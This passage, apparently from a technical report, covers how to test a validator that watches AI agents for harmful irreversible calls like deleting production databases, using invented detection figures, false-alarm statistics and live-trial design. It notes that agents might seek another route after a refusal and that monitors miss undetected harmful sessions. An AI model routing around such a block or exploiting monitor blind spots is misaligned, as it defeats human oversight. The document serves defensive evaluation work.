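The table shows invented results for the decaying danger score, tested on 50 harmful sessions and 20,000 legitimate ones.

| Score limit | Harmful sessions flagged | Flagged before the irreversible call ran | Alerts per 1,000 legitimate sessions |
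|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47 | 44 | 31 |
| 8 | 42 | 35 | 9 |
| 10 | 36 | 20 | 2 |

When the limit rises from 8 to 10, the validator flags six fewer harmful sessions overall but 15 fewer in time, because the agent often reaches the higher limit only after another deletion. The company should use the "before" column to choose the limit for irreversible calls.

A small test can't establish a very low false alarm rate. If a validator raises no alerts in n legitimate sessions, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With the 123 legitimate GPT-4o sessions in AgentDojo, that limit would be about 2.4%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 11,000, the company would need about 33,000 legitimate sessions without an alert.

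Replay also can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal, because the recorded session continued without one. If the validator had denied the call, the agent might have corrected it, given up or tried another route. The test should therefore count only the first alert in each session, and the company should also run live agents in the copied system with blocking switched on.

Those live trials should cover events that rarely occur in ordinary recordings. Zhou and Zhang recommend including timeouts, withdrawn permissions and two agents acting at the same moment. They would count blocked attempts separately from violations that went through, and also count legitimate plans that the validator wrongly rejected. The trials should accept any permitted way of completing the task, since an agent can depart from the recorded plan without doing anything wrong.

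Logging mode shows how many alerts the company will get in practice and whether any fields are missing from the live trace. It doesn't reveal misses, because nobody investigates sessions without an alert. Reviewing a random sample of those sessions hardly helps, because harmful ones are so rare. In the earlier example, the detector misses one harmful session among nearly 99,000 without an alert, so a sample of 500 would have about a 0.5% chance of including it. The staged attacks measure misses better.

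While the new validator is only logging calls, the company should keep its existing protections. Until the test is complete, a person should approve any call that could delete a production database.
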